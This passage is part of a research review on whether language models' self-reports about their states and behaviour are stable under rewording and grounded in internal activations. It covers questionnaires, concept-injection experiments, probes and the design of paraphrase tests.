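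Another part of Tagliabue and Dung's study is closer to a rewording test. They asked the three Claude models what they would most like to talk about or work on, 100 times with the ending "if you could select anything" and 100 times with "if given complete freedom". A smaller model extracted five keywords from each reply. For Sonnet 4, "consciousness" appeared 80 times with the first ending and 79 with the second. For Opus 4, it fell from 74 to 49, while "understanding" rose from 66 to 84. For Sonnet 3.7, "AI" fell from 78 to 39.

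If a keyword is counted at most once per reply, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 between two sets of 100 replies. The changes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 are larger than that, so the question's ending probably affected the answers. The word "freedom" may explain some of the change. When the researchers ended the question with an offer of 500 tokens instead, Sonnet 3.7's answers again resembled those for "select anything". Opus 4's main themes remained after the rewording, though their order changed, which is milder instability than the questionnaire scores might suggest.

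### Rewording the statements themselves

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, tested rewording much more extensively. They built a questionnaire with two scales of 24 statements each. One scale covers distress, loss of control and other things that developers tend to train models not to say about themselves. The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Every statement has three forms: the original, a paraphrase with a uniform seven-point response scale, and a new statement about the same trait. The researchers gave all three forms to 41 models, presenting each statement in a separate call.

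Scores on the same scale had an average correlation of 0.84 between forms, compared with 0.27 between different scales. Models that reported a lot of warmth under one wording generally did so under another. As with confidence scores, however, a correlation can't show whether the scores stayed at the same level.

Results for single statements were much less stable. For each statement, the researchers divided how much models differ when they answer as themselves by how much they differ when they answer as a typical person. They compared these ratios with ones from eight months earlier. The correlation was 0.54 for the original statements, 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.11 for the new statements. Since even identical wording gave a correlation of only 0.54, most of the gap between the paraphrases' 0.39 and a perfect correlation was not due to rewording.

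This resembles the pattern for factual questions, where rewording changes many individual verdicts but barely changes the average. Averaging over 24 statements cancels much of the noise in each one. This may also help explain why the result differs from earlier work that *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites, in which models' personality scores changed with paraphrasing, the order of the items and the preceding conversation.

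Averaging doesn't always help, though. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased the 62 items of a political questionnaire to compare models' answers in different languages. Answers to the original and paraphrased items were strongly related. But GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.1 points between two languages with the official wording, and the difference disappeared with the paraphrases. Small changes in the same direction across several items add up instead of cancelling, and a comparison between two scores can be affected by such changes in both.

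Some changes to a statement alter its meaning as well as its wording. Plisiecki and colleagues found that paraphrases of the statements about warmth and meaning measured the same thing only if they still described an experience. Versions that began "I process" did not. That seems reasonable, because a system can process happy events without claiming to enjoy them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared direct statements about a trait with scenarios meant to reveal it. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Yet models' scores on the final questionnaire were almost identical from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965.

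*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that models' scores on two standard personality questionnaires barely changed across repeated runs and different temperatures. This shows that the same wording tends to get the same answers, but not that the answers would stay the same if the questions were changed.

### One self-prediction in five wordings

A self-report about behaviour has an advantage over one about wellbeing, because researchers can check whether it is true. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked models that process both images and text to predict their own answers. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and named the film's genres. It also predicted the genres it would name if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item and compared the answers.

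The models changed their answers far more often than they predicted. Across ten models, the median predicted rate of change on the film task was 9.6%, and the median actual rate was 70.1%. The actual rate is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. Asking for the self-report also altered the genres for about 60% of inputs, even when the material was identical. But the median actual rate was still at least 60.6% when both sides of the comparison used the same prompt.

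The original request included a hint that repeating the answer was the expected response whenever the missing item would add nothing. To test whether this hint lowered the predictions, the researchers tried four other wordings on two of the models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives the median predicted rates for the film task and for 55 driving questions in which the model saw only three of a car's six camera views.

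| Request | Films, % | Driving, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the hint | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| The two options in reverse order | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Changing and repeating described as equally expected | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| Hint removed, questions reworded and reordered | 20.9 | 14.8 |
| Hint removed, nothing else changed | 32.0 | 6.7 |
| Actual rate of change | 68.8 | 25.7 |

Reversing the options made almost no difference, while removing the hint tripled the predicted rate for films. The hint doesn't mention films or posters, but it reveals what the person asking expects, so removing it changes more than the phrasing. Comparing the last two versions without the hint gives a better idea of the effect of wording. The reworded version produced lower predictions than the plain removal for films (20.9% versus 32.0%) but higher ones for driving (14.8% versus 6.7%). Rewording seems to matter, but not in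 a consistent direction. The exact sizes are uncertain because each median covers only two models with two kinds of missing input, and one driving question is worth nearly two percentage points.

Although the exact number a model gives for its own behaviour can depend heavily on how the request is worded, the main finding, that models tend to underestimate change, held under the alternative wordings. The actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of the 64 combinations of model, task, missing input and alternative wording, and fell below it in only 4. On two further tasks, which presented mathematical problems as text or as a picture, the median prediction was zero under every wording.

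### When the answer ought to change

A small change in wording can also change the meaning of a question. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) demonstrates this with two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The study is self-published, and its only reviewers were AI agents. The models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal. Before each estimate, they read that some sources gave a particular figure, which was about three times too high or too low. Such a figure is called an anchor because people's estimates tend to move towards it.

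In the first experiment, the models listed anything in the prompt that "could bias" their estimate. They named the anchor in 100% of trials when they made the list before the estimate and 99.4% when they made it afterwards. The author had preregistered a prediction (recorded it before the data came in) that the order would matter, but it did not. In a second preregistered experiment, the models listed only what had "actually changed" their estimate, and the rates fell to 8.9% and 5.0%.

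The two questions have different meanings, so this drop should not count as instability. A misleading number could bias an estimate even if it didn't do so this time. The anchor moved a model's typical answer by at least 15% in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and problem. For most of the others, "yes, it could" and "no, it didn't" were probably both correct. A test that treated the two questions as paraphrases would wrongly penalise a model for answering them differently.

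Part of the drop also came from the scoring. A second model judged whether each list named the anchor, and its instructions became stricter along with the question. Under the original, looser instructions, between 42% and 79% of a sample of lists from the second experiment counted as naming the anchor, depending on the group. The models did write something different when the question changed, but the true difference is smaller than 91 points.

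The "actually changed" reports were somewhat informative. Models named the anchor in 10 of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the other 336. They still missed it more than half the time when it seemed to matter. The comparison is rough because the study measured movement from the median of only five estimates made without an anchor, and some estimates would have moved that far by chance. The difference also depended on the stricter scoring. With the looser instructions, models mentioned the anchor slightly more often when it had made no difference.

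### Sampling the same self-report 30 times

A researcher can also ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (Balani and Panda, 2026) did this for claims of subjective experience. It built on an experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), which found a prompt that reliably produces such claims.

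Berg and colleagues prompted seven models to focus on the act of focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input. After the model replied, a second message asked what the direct subjective experience was, if there was any, and another model judged whether the answer reported an experience. In 50 trials per model, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience 66% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, and two GPT and three Claude models every time. Six of the seven models almost never reported one when the earlier prompt was about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or when there was no earlier prompt. The exception, Claude Opus 4, reported one in 100% of trials with no earlier prompt and 82% after the history task.

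Berg and colleagues also wrote four other versions of the prompt, such as one about noticing the act of noticing, and report consistently high rates for all of them, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But all five versions, unlike the control prompts, forbid some kind of detached commentary. Four rule out abstract or conceptual explanation, and the fifth rules out third-person description. The usual denial, in which a model explains that it is an AI without experiences, arguably comes close to such commentary. The models may therefore have been following some form of this restriction, and testing more phrasings that contain it can't rule that out.

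In another experiment, Berg and colleagues changed the strength of internal features associated with deception and roleplay in Llama 3.3 70B. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and 16% when they amplified them. They take this as evidence that the claims aren't merely roleplay. The result could also mean that the features help produce the model's trained denials of consciousness, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

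Balani and Panda tested whether a model makes the same claim each time it answers a question. They asked a Gemini model four questions about its experience, each after the focusing prompt. For comparison, they also asked four philosophical questions with no settled answer, such as whether free will exists, and four questions with a checkable answer, such as a derivative. Gemini answered each question 30 times, in fresh conversations at a temperature of 0.7. A model then reduced every answer to a short claim so that differences in style would count for less. The claim was a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) with a brief reason, except on the checkable questions, where it was the conclusion and the method.

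Their instability score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the claims' embeddings, the same formula Grewal and colleagues use for uncertainty. With 30 answers, the average covers 435 pairs.

| Group | Average instability | Range over four questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own experience | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
| Unresolvable philosophical questions | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Questions with a checkable answer | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

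The model's claims about its own experience varied more than its claims about free will or moral realism, although no one can check either kind of claim. One checkable question, about whether some code was correct, scored 0.187, which is inside the range for the philosophical questions and contradicts Balani and Panda's statement that none of the three groups overlap. The difference between the checkable and philosophical groups was also not quite significant (p = 0.057).

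The model answered the code question correctly all 30 times, so its conclusion never changed, and its whole score of 0.187 must come from the method it described, the wording that survived the extraction, or noise in the embeddings. A score of 0.19 on free will could likewise mean that the model took the same position every time for slightly different reasons. An entropy over the four extracted stances would distinguish this from a change in position. It would be zero for a model that always denied having experiences and 0.69 nats for one that denied them half the time and was uncertain the other half.

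The questions about experience came after the focusing prompt and the model's own reply to it. That reply was different in every trial, so the 30 answers to each question followed 30 different conversations, whereas the 30 answers about free will all followed the same text. Some of the extra instability may come from this varied context. Asking about free will after the focusing prompt, and about experience without it, would show how much of it does.

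A result from Berg and colleagues seems to show the opposite. When they asked models for five adjectives describing their current state, the answers were more alike after the focusing prompt than after any control (average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628). But they compared answers to one question across several conditions and seven models, while Balani and Panda compared answers to different questions within one model family. A prompt about focus may well make every model choose words such as "focused" and "present", even if a model still gives no consistent answer about whether those words describe an experience.

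## Does a report that follows the prompt's meaning describe the model's own state?

A self-report that follows the prompt's meaning doesn't necessarily describe anything inside the model. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure the internal state separately, or change it while keeping the text the same. Experiments of both kinds show that a model's activations can affect what it reports about itself, but the reports miss a lot and irrelevant text easily changes them.

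### From stability to self-knowledge

If a model's self-report stays the same when the question is reworded but changes when the question's meaning changes, it's reasonable to conclude that the model responds to the meaning. This doesn't show that the report describes a real state of the model.

A model can give stable answers about a fictional character's feelings without having those feelings itself. If someone asks it in twenty different ways whether Sherlock Holmes gets bored between cases, it will probably say yes every time. If they ask whether Holmes enjoys the idleness, the answer will change. The answers follow the meaning of the question, but they come from Conan Doyle's stories. Training text also contains many descriptions of how AI systems talk about themselves, so a model could answer questions about its own mood in much the same way.

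If a model reports low wellbeing after a gloomy conversation, the report may reflect a gloomy internal state, or the model may have inferred a suitable answer from the conversation. Ordinary prompting can't easily separate these two explanations, because the prompt largely determines the model's activations.

### A tool that did nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider gave models text that implied relief without changing their situation. Four commercial models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new requirement. Nobody told the models that the task was impossible. With every tool call, a model had to describe its current state in words and rate how aversive that state was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

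In ten runs, each model could also call a tool that supposedly reset its internal processing to a neutral baseline. The tool's description recommended it for moments of "strain" or "resistance". The tool returned a message saying the reset was complete but had no effect on the task. In ten other runs, the models had a neutral tool that reported the system was operational.

Szeider compared a model's rating when it called one of these tools with its rating at the next call. After the relief tool, ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. The table gives the average change for each model and also covers three follow-up versions of the relief tool.

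| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief description only | Relief response only | Instruction to ignore framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

All four models reported less aversiveness after the relief tool, but GPT-5.1's drop wasn't significantly larger than after the neutral tool. Its rating had little room to drop, since it averaged only 2.08 when GPT-5.1 called the relief tool, compared with 4.00 to 4.66 for the other models.

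The models chose when to call the tools, which complicates the comparison. Only the relief tool was described as something to use under strain, so the models may have called it when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. But ratings also rose less over a whole session when the relief tool was available, by 0.65 points instead of 1.60 for Opus and by 1.26 instead of 2.78 for Grok. The timing of the calls can't explain that difference, though fewer rejections may have contributed to it for Grok, which made about a third of its calls to the relief tool.

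To find out which text mattered, Szeider paired the relief description with a plainer response, and the relief response with a plainer description. The description seems to matter more for GPT-5.1 and Grok, but the two versions affected Gemini almost equally. Szeider calls the description the primary driver, which is probably too strong as a claim about all four models. The plainer texts weren't neutral, since the response still said that the processing state "has been reset" and the description offered "a fresh start". The description was also in the prompt before and after the call, so it can't have lowered the rating on its own. It presumably affected how the model interpreted the call.

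In the last version, an added instruction told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. The instruction failed for Gemini and Grok, whose ratings still fell after they used the relief tool. Gemini's average change was −2.41 with each run weighted equally and −1.71 with each use weighted equally. Grok's ratings also fell by 0.57 after the neutral tool, so about half of its fall would probably have occurred with any tool. Opus stopped using the relief tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable estimate, so these two models provide little evidence either way.

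These reports follow the meaning of text that has no bearing on the task. The wellbeing questionnaire gave similar results, with scores that changed after a request for a code block or a story about two unhappy people. However, the models' verbal descriptions of their state changed much less than their ratings. The share of descriptions that Szeider classed as positive rose from 34.5% to 39.4% after the relief tool, a difference within the range of chance.

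Szeider points out that the relief text may have changed an internal state that the models then reported accurately. Similarly, a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill is telling the truth when they say so. The experiment can't distinguish an accurate report from text that the model writes to fit the story. In either case, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going.

This caveat limits what a semantic invariance test can show. Szeider describes invariance as necessary for a faithful report, but under the placebo explanation a faithful report would fail the test. Invariance is necessary only if the report should track the state of the task. Passing the test also isn't enough to show that a report is faithful, as Szeider acknowledges.

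### Asking changes the reading

One can check whether a report matches an internal state by measuring the state with a probe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, did this for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state, they found a direction in the model's activations that separates contrasting replies, such as happy and sad ones. The probe score is how far the activations point in that direction. They then asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9 at different points in a conversation, without showing it any earlier ratings.

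Their first version reached an optimistic conclusion. It covered 40 conversations per model and focused on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When the program always took the most likely digit, the ratings were stuck at one or a few values. The researchers therefore averaged the digits by their probabilities:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot P(i)$$

For example, if 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected rating is 6.8. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, the expected rating falls to 6.6, although the most likely digit is still 7. These expected ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track a model's internal states.

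The current version, *Don't Ask*, largely reverses that conclusion. It covers eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, with 100 conversations for each, and uses probe scores from before and after the question. Where the association was significant, ratings explained 13.6% of the variance in the probe score after the question (a correlation of about 0.37), but only 2.0% before it (about 0.14). The first version also used probe scores from before the question, so the timing of the measurement can't fully explain why its results were so much stronger.

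Asking any question moved the probe score by about three standard deviations, which is more than nearly all of the score's normal variation. A rating given after the question may therefore describe a state that the question created. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that researchers should show that such a rating tracks the earlier state before using it to measure that state.

Part of this shift may come from the probe rather than the model's mood. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary replies, but the later score comes from the step where the model produces its rating. Probes can give misleading readings on unfamiliar kinds of text, as truth probes do. The later score may also pick up the digit the model is about to write, which would make the 13.6% too generous.

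The ratings weren't specific to the state in question, either. A rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for another concept than with the probe for its own concept. Ratings of different concepts also moved together more than the probe scores did. At the same point in a conversation, the average correlation between ratings was 0.23, while the average between probe scores was −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it.

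The models also rated themselves and the user similarly. A model's self-rating was associated with its rating of the assistant in the third person (0.31 to 0.44, depending on the concept) and almost as strongly with its rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38). For focus, the association with its rating of the user was the stronger of the two. One would expect this if a model partly rates the mood of the conversation and gives similar answers about everyone in it.

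Larger models did better in some respects. Their self-ratings differed more from their ratings of the user, and their ratings of different concepts were less alike. But the ratings didn't track the earlier probe score any better, and they didn't become more specific to the right probe. These trends come from only three Llama and four Gemma models. The researchers also used a compressed version of every model, which may have affected the ratings and the probes.

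The model's activations do influence its ratings, though. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along one of the four directions, a method called steering, the ratings changed as expected. But they asked about each concept with only one wording, so it isn't clear how much of this effect would remain if the question were rephrased.

### Injecting a known state

In concept injection, experimenters create the model's state themselves, so they don't have to work out what it is. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method with Claude models in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

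To inject "bread", they first run the model on the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer. Then they subtract the average activations for 100 unrelated words, which leaves a vector $v$ that represents bread. During the test, they add this vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

According to the prompt, a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials. The model is asked whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so if the model answers yes more often when there is one, the text can't explain the difference.

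Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of trials that had one and in none that didn't. Detection varied widely among the 500 concepts. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time, including garlic every time, and never detected 63 others, including silk. Sometimes the model denied an injection that had affected its reply. When "mirrors" was injected, Gemma denied any injected thought and then wrote about the limits of self-perception.

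Macar and colleagues also tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3 235B. The table shows detection and false alarms, which are claims of an injection when there was none.

| Version | What the prompt does | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Says half the trials have an injection | Moderate, higher for Qwen | None |
| Alternative | Offers a free choice of topic if there is no injection | Moderate, higher for Qwen | None |
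| Skeptical | Claims only 20% of trials have an injection and asks for caution | Moderate, higher for Qwen | None |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate | None |
| Structured | Requires a fixed yes-or-no format | Suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen | |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations | Lower in both | Higher in both |
| Unprompted | Only asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Lower in both | Higher in both |

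The paper's opening summary gives a false-alarm rate of 0% "across diverse prompts", but that isn't true of the last two versions. The alternative and anti-reward versions rule out one simple explanation, that a model might claim to detect a thought just so it can talk about the injected concept. Detection continued when the model could talk about any concept without claiming an injection, and when it lost points for naming a concept.

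Most of these versions aren't paraphrases, since they change what the model knows or what it has to do. A model that misses an injection when asked if it notices "anything unusual" may have understood a vaguer question. Changing the trial number comes closest to changing only the wording. Macar and colleagues number their trials from 1 to 10, and the 0% rate applies only to those numbers. When the prompt contains "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably claims to detect a thought about apples. The number is no evidence of an injection, so the model is clearly not responding to meaning alone.

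The dialogue format also affected whether the model raised false alarms. Gemma still detected some injections without false alarms when the researchers removed the formatting that marks turns in a chat, swapped the user and assistant roles, or left the roles out. But it began to claim injections that hadn't happened when the prompt presented the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between characters named Alice and Bob.

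### Detection or a tendency to say yes?

An injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. Macar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which steering shifted Mistral 22B's answers towards "yes" about as much on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injections.

They tested this explanation with pairs of opposite injections. If a single direction in the activations produces a yes, and adding the vector for garlic minus the vector for trees pushes the model towards yes, then adding trees minus garlic should push it away. But both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, a result that a single direction can't produce.

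*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process images as well as text. Concept injections didn't make these models agree more often with unrelated false statements. They agreed with at most 8% of these statements with a concept injection, compared with 5% to 10% without one or with a random vector. A general tendency to agree therefore doesn't explain detection in these models, though it may explain it in Mistral.

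Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a question without a yes-or-no answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses prompts with ten labelled words, injects a concept at one of them and asks the model for that word's label. A bias towards yes would not help with this task. According to Macar and colleagues, earlier work had found above-chance accuracy on a similar task.

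Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma produces its answer. Some features in the later layers, called "gates", promote the answer "No" when nothing unusual has happened. An injection activates many other features that suppress the gates, which lets the model report a detection. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed levels into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the internal state can therefore produce or remove the report while the prompt stays the same.

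A model can report an injection without identifying what was injected. Qwen3-VL 8B, one of the models in *Did I See It or Think It?*, reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and it never reported an injection when there was none. But it named the right concept only 3.3% of the time. When the prompt didn't ask about thoughts, steering alone made it produce the right word 8.7% of the time. Adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has knowledge of its own state, so correct naming is weaker evidence of that knowledge than it seems.

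### When a model reports nothing

Models can also fail to report a state that affects them. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into the earlier part of a conversation and asked the model about it later. The model usually denied the injection, but its middle layers contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last layers. With the original prompt, the model showed almost no ability to detect injections (0.3%). Adding accurate information to the prompt about how a model might introspect raised detection to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

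Training may contribute to these denials. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse harmful requests. With a weaker injection than in the main test, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states. But training also seems to make the reports informative. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a family of models whose intermediate stages are public, the models began to claim an injection more often when there was one once developers trained them to prefer better replies over worse ones.

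Researchers should therefore check that there was something to notice before they treat a model's failure to report a change as a lack of self-knowledge. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish runs with an intervention from runs without one. At the layer of the intervention, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% for Mistral 7B, and at two later layers it made no errors for either model. If these models fail to report the intervention, the reason isn't a missing signal. The same check is relevant to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that models do not report injected pain states. That study used more than one wording. In one, the model is asked which of several options best describes any change it noticed. In another, it is told that a researcher can inject patterns and is asked whether it noticed one.

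### Could the input explain the result?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models can produce some apparent introspection from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one, researchers project the model's activations for each sentence onto a chosen direction and use the result to give the sentence one of two labels. The model sees several labelled sentences and has to predict the label of a new one. Earlier researchers took success as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

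The sentences describe everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her, and the direction comes from a probe for moral violations. The labels therefore largely match ordinary moral judgements. A model can predict the labels by judging the sentences, without access to its activations.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before they trained the probe. The new direction still gave each sentence a label based on the model's activations, but the label no longer matched an obvious meaning. The accuracy of two Llama models fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the main directions of variation in the activations. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, before the network's layers had processed them, did about as well as the models.

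An experiment on conflicting beliefs gave a similar result. A model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false alternative in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted the right category 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the input embeddings of the country and the false answer was right 57% and 50% of the time, respectively.

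These controls show that the original successes don't require introspection, but they don't show that models lack it. An arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from a few examples even for a system with some access to its activations. Singh and colleagues claim only that the evidence is insufficient.

Concept injection is harder to explain this way, because the text is the same in both kinds of trial. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that a model may detect that something is odd without recognising that the oddness is in its own activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

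When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. That isn't clearly a mistake, since the right option was missing and telling a model that it is obsessed with bread in a sense puts a thought into it. In a fairer test with all three options, Llama did little better than chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported anything in either test. None of the three models reliably distinguished a change to the prompt from a change to the activations.

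A report can be accurate about a state but wrong about its cause. Someone who correctly reports feeling dizzy may blame a fever when the cause is low blood pressure. The results of the three-option test therefore count against the claim that models recognise interference with their activations, but not against the weaker claim that their reports depend on an internal state. Prompt wording also complicates the results. Singh and colleagues tried two prompt styles for each test and reported the one that best reproduced the earlier detection results. They also noted that the models were often sensitive to the order of the options.

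Part of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. A language model's judgement that a film review is positive depends on its activations, as does everything else it writes, but nobody calls that judgement introspection. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a separate process that monitors the model's other processing. They argue that the gates Macar and colleagues found could belong to such a process or to an ordinary detector of anomalies. Macar and colleagues claim only that the reports are grounded in internal states in a nontrivial way. The gate experiments support this, at least for injected concepts in Gemma.

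### Reports that follow the examples

Even an accurate self-report may come from the prompt rather than from the model reading its own state. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, points out that for any system that reads its internal state, one could build another that gives the same answers to the same prompts without reading its state. If each prompt always occurs with the same state, the two systems will be equally accurate. A researcher has to change the state and the prompt separately to tell them apart.

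Konrad steered three small models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to 20 questions. Konrad then asked the same models, without steering, what they would answer under a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers from a different emotion, such as anger. Konrad counted the content words each report shared with the model's actual answer under the wrong emotion, and subtracted the overlap with its answer under the right one. A positive score means the report was closer to the answer under the wrong emotion.

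| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong examples, structured reply | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Same, with the correct emotion label | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Same, with a false emotion label | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The wrong examples shifted all three models' reports towards the wrong emotion, and Konrad found that paraphrasing the examples didn't remove the effect. Correct labels reduced the shift to about zero. With false labels, Gemma's and Llama's reports again shifted towards the wrong emotion, although the examples were the same. The models seem to have responded to what the prompt implied about the examples as well as to their wording.

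The effects are small. A report that exactly matched the right answer would score between −0.75 and −0.96, so the wrong examples moved Llama's reports by about 14% of that distance and the other models' by less. The scores without examples are close to zero, which suggests that the models could barely predict their steered answers. But word overlap can miss correct predictions, so the scores may understate how well the models predicted those answers.

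Following the examples may also be reasonable, because examples in a prompt usually show what kind of answer someone wants. The model was also not being steered when it made its report, so it had no joy or anger to examine. The experiment tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour despite misleading examples, which is different from noticing a state it is in.

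## How should a rewording test be designed?

A good rewording test compares a model's answers to repeated runs of the same prompt, to paraphrases checked to have the same meaning, and to edits of similar size that change the meaning. Before running the test, the researcher should decide which paraphrases count and how small a difference in answers is too small to matter.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

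Results from one kind of paraphrase may not apply to others. Ahtesham and Zhong used eight paraphrase styles, including formal, casual, passive and verbose. In Qwen2.5 7B, the squared shift in activations along one set of directions was about 2.5 times as large for verbose rewrites as for rewrites in question form. A test should therefore cover changes in synonyms, grammar and style, and report the results for each separately.

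*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a rewording test that shows most of the steps. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged both need attention. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model is asked which it would deal with first. The researchers measured how often models chose the person or animal and whether rewording the prompts changed that rate.

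Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep every physical fact, number and option and to add no hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then independently judged whether each rewrite meant the same as the original, kept the task's constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. The last criterion matters because an exact copy would pass the other three. If either judge rejected a rewrite on any criterion, the researchers dropped that prompt, which left 262 prompts.

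They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. The error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 15 bad paraphrases among the 262.

Ideally, a judge should be neither the model that wrote the paraphrases nor one of the models being tested. A tested model that also acts as a judge may tend to accept the paraphrases it interprets the same way as the originals, which would make it look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues used GLM 5.3 Flash both as a judge and as one of the four models they tested on the paraphrases.

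The judges should also be tested. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a tool for altering prompts, had Llama 3.3 70B judge both edits meant to preserve meaning and edits known to change the content. The judge accepted 67% of the meaning-preserving edits on average and 15% of the content-changing ones, so it could distinguish them but made mistakes. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The printed example is cut off there, but a question that begins this way is almost certainly not asking for the capital's name.

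The researcher should decide which paraphrases to accept before looking at any answers. Otherwise, they may look for faults only in the paraphrases that changed a result. Dropping rejected paraphrases is also safer than repairing them. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad paraphrase 5% of the time, and the researcher keeps submitting new bad versions until one passes, there is about a 40% chance that one will pass within ten attempts. The drawback of dropping them is that the results only cover prompts that were easy to reword.

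### Prompts that belong together

The 262 prompts came from only 34 physical scenarios, or families. Many of the prompts differ only in the breed of dog or the age of the person. If a paraphrase makes a model more likely to save the e-book reader from a Labrador's puddle, it will probably also affect the prompt about a spaniel. Treating the prompts as 262 independent pieces of evidence would make the result look too precise.

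Suppose the effects of rewording have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. With 7.7 prompts per family on average, the variance of the overall result is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of about

$$1 + (7.7 - 1) \times 0.5 = 4.35$$

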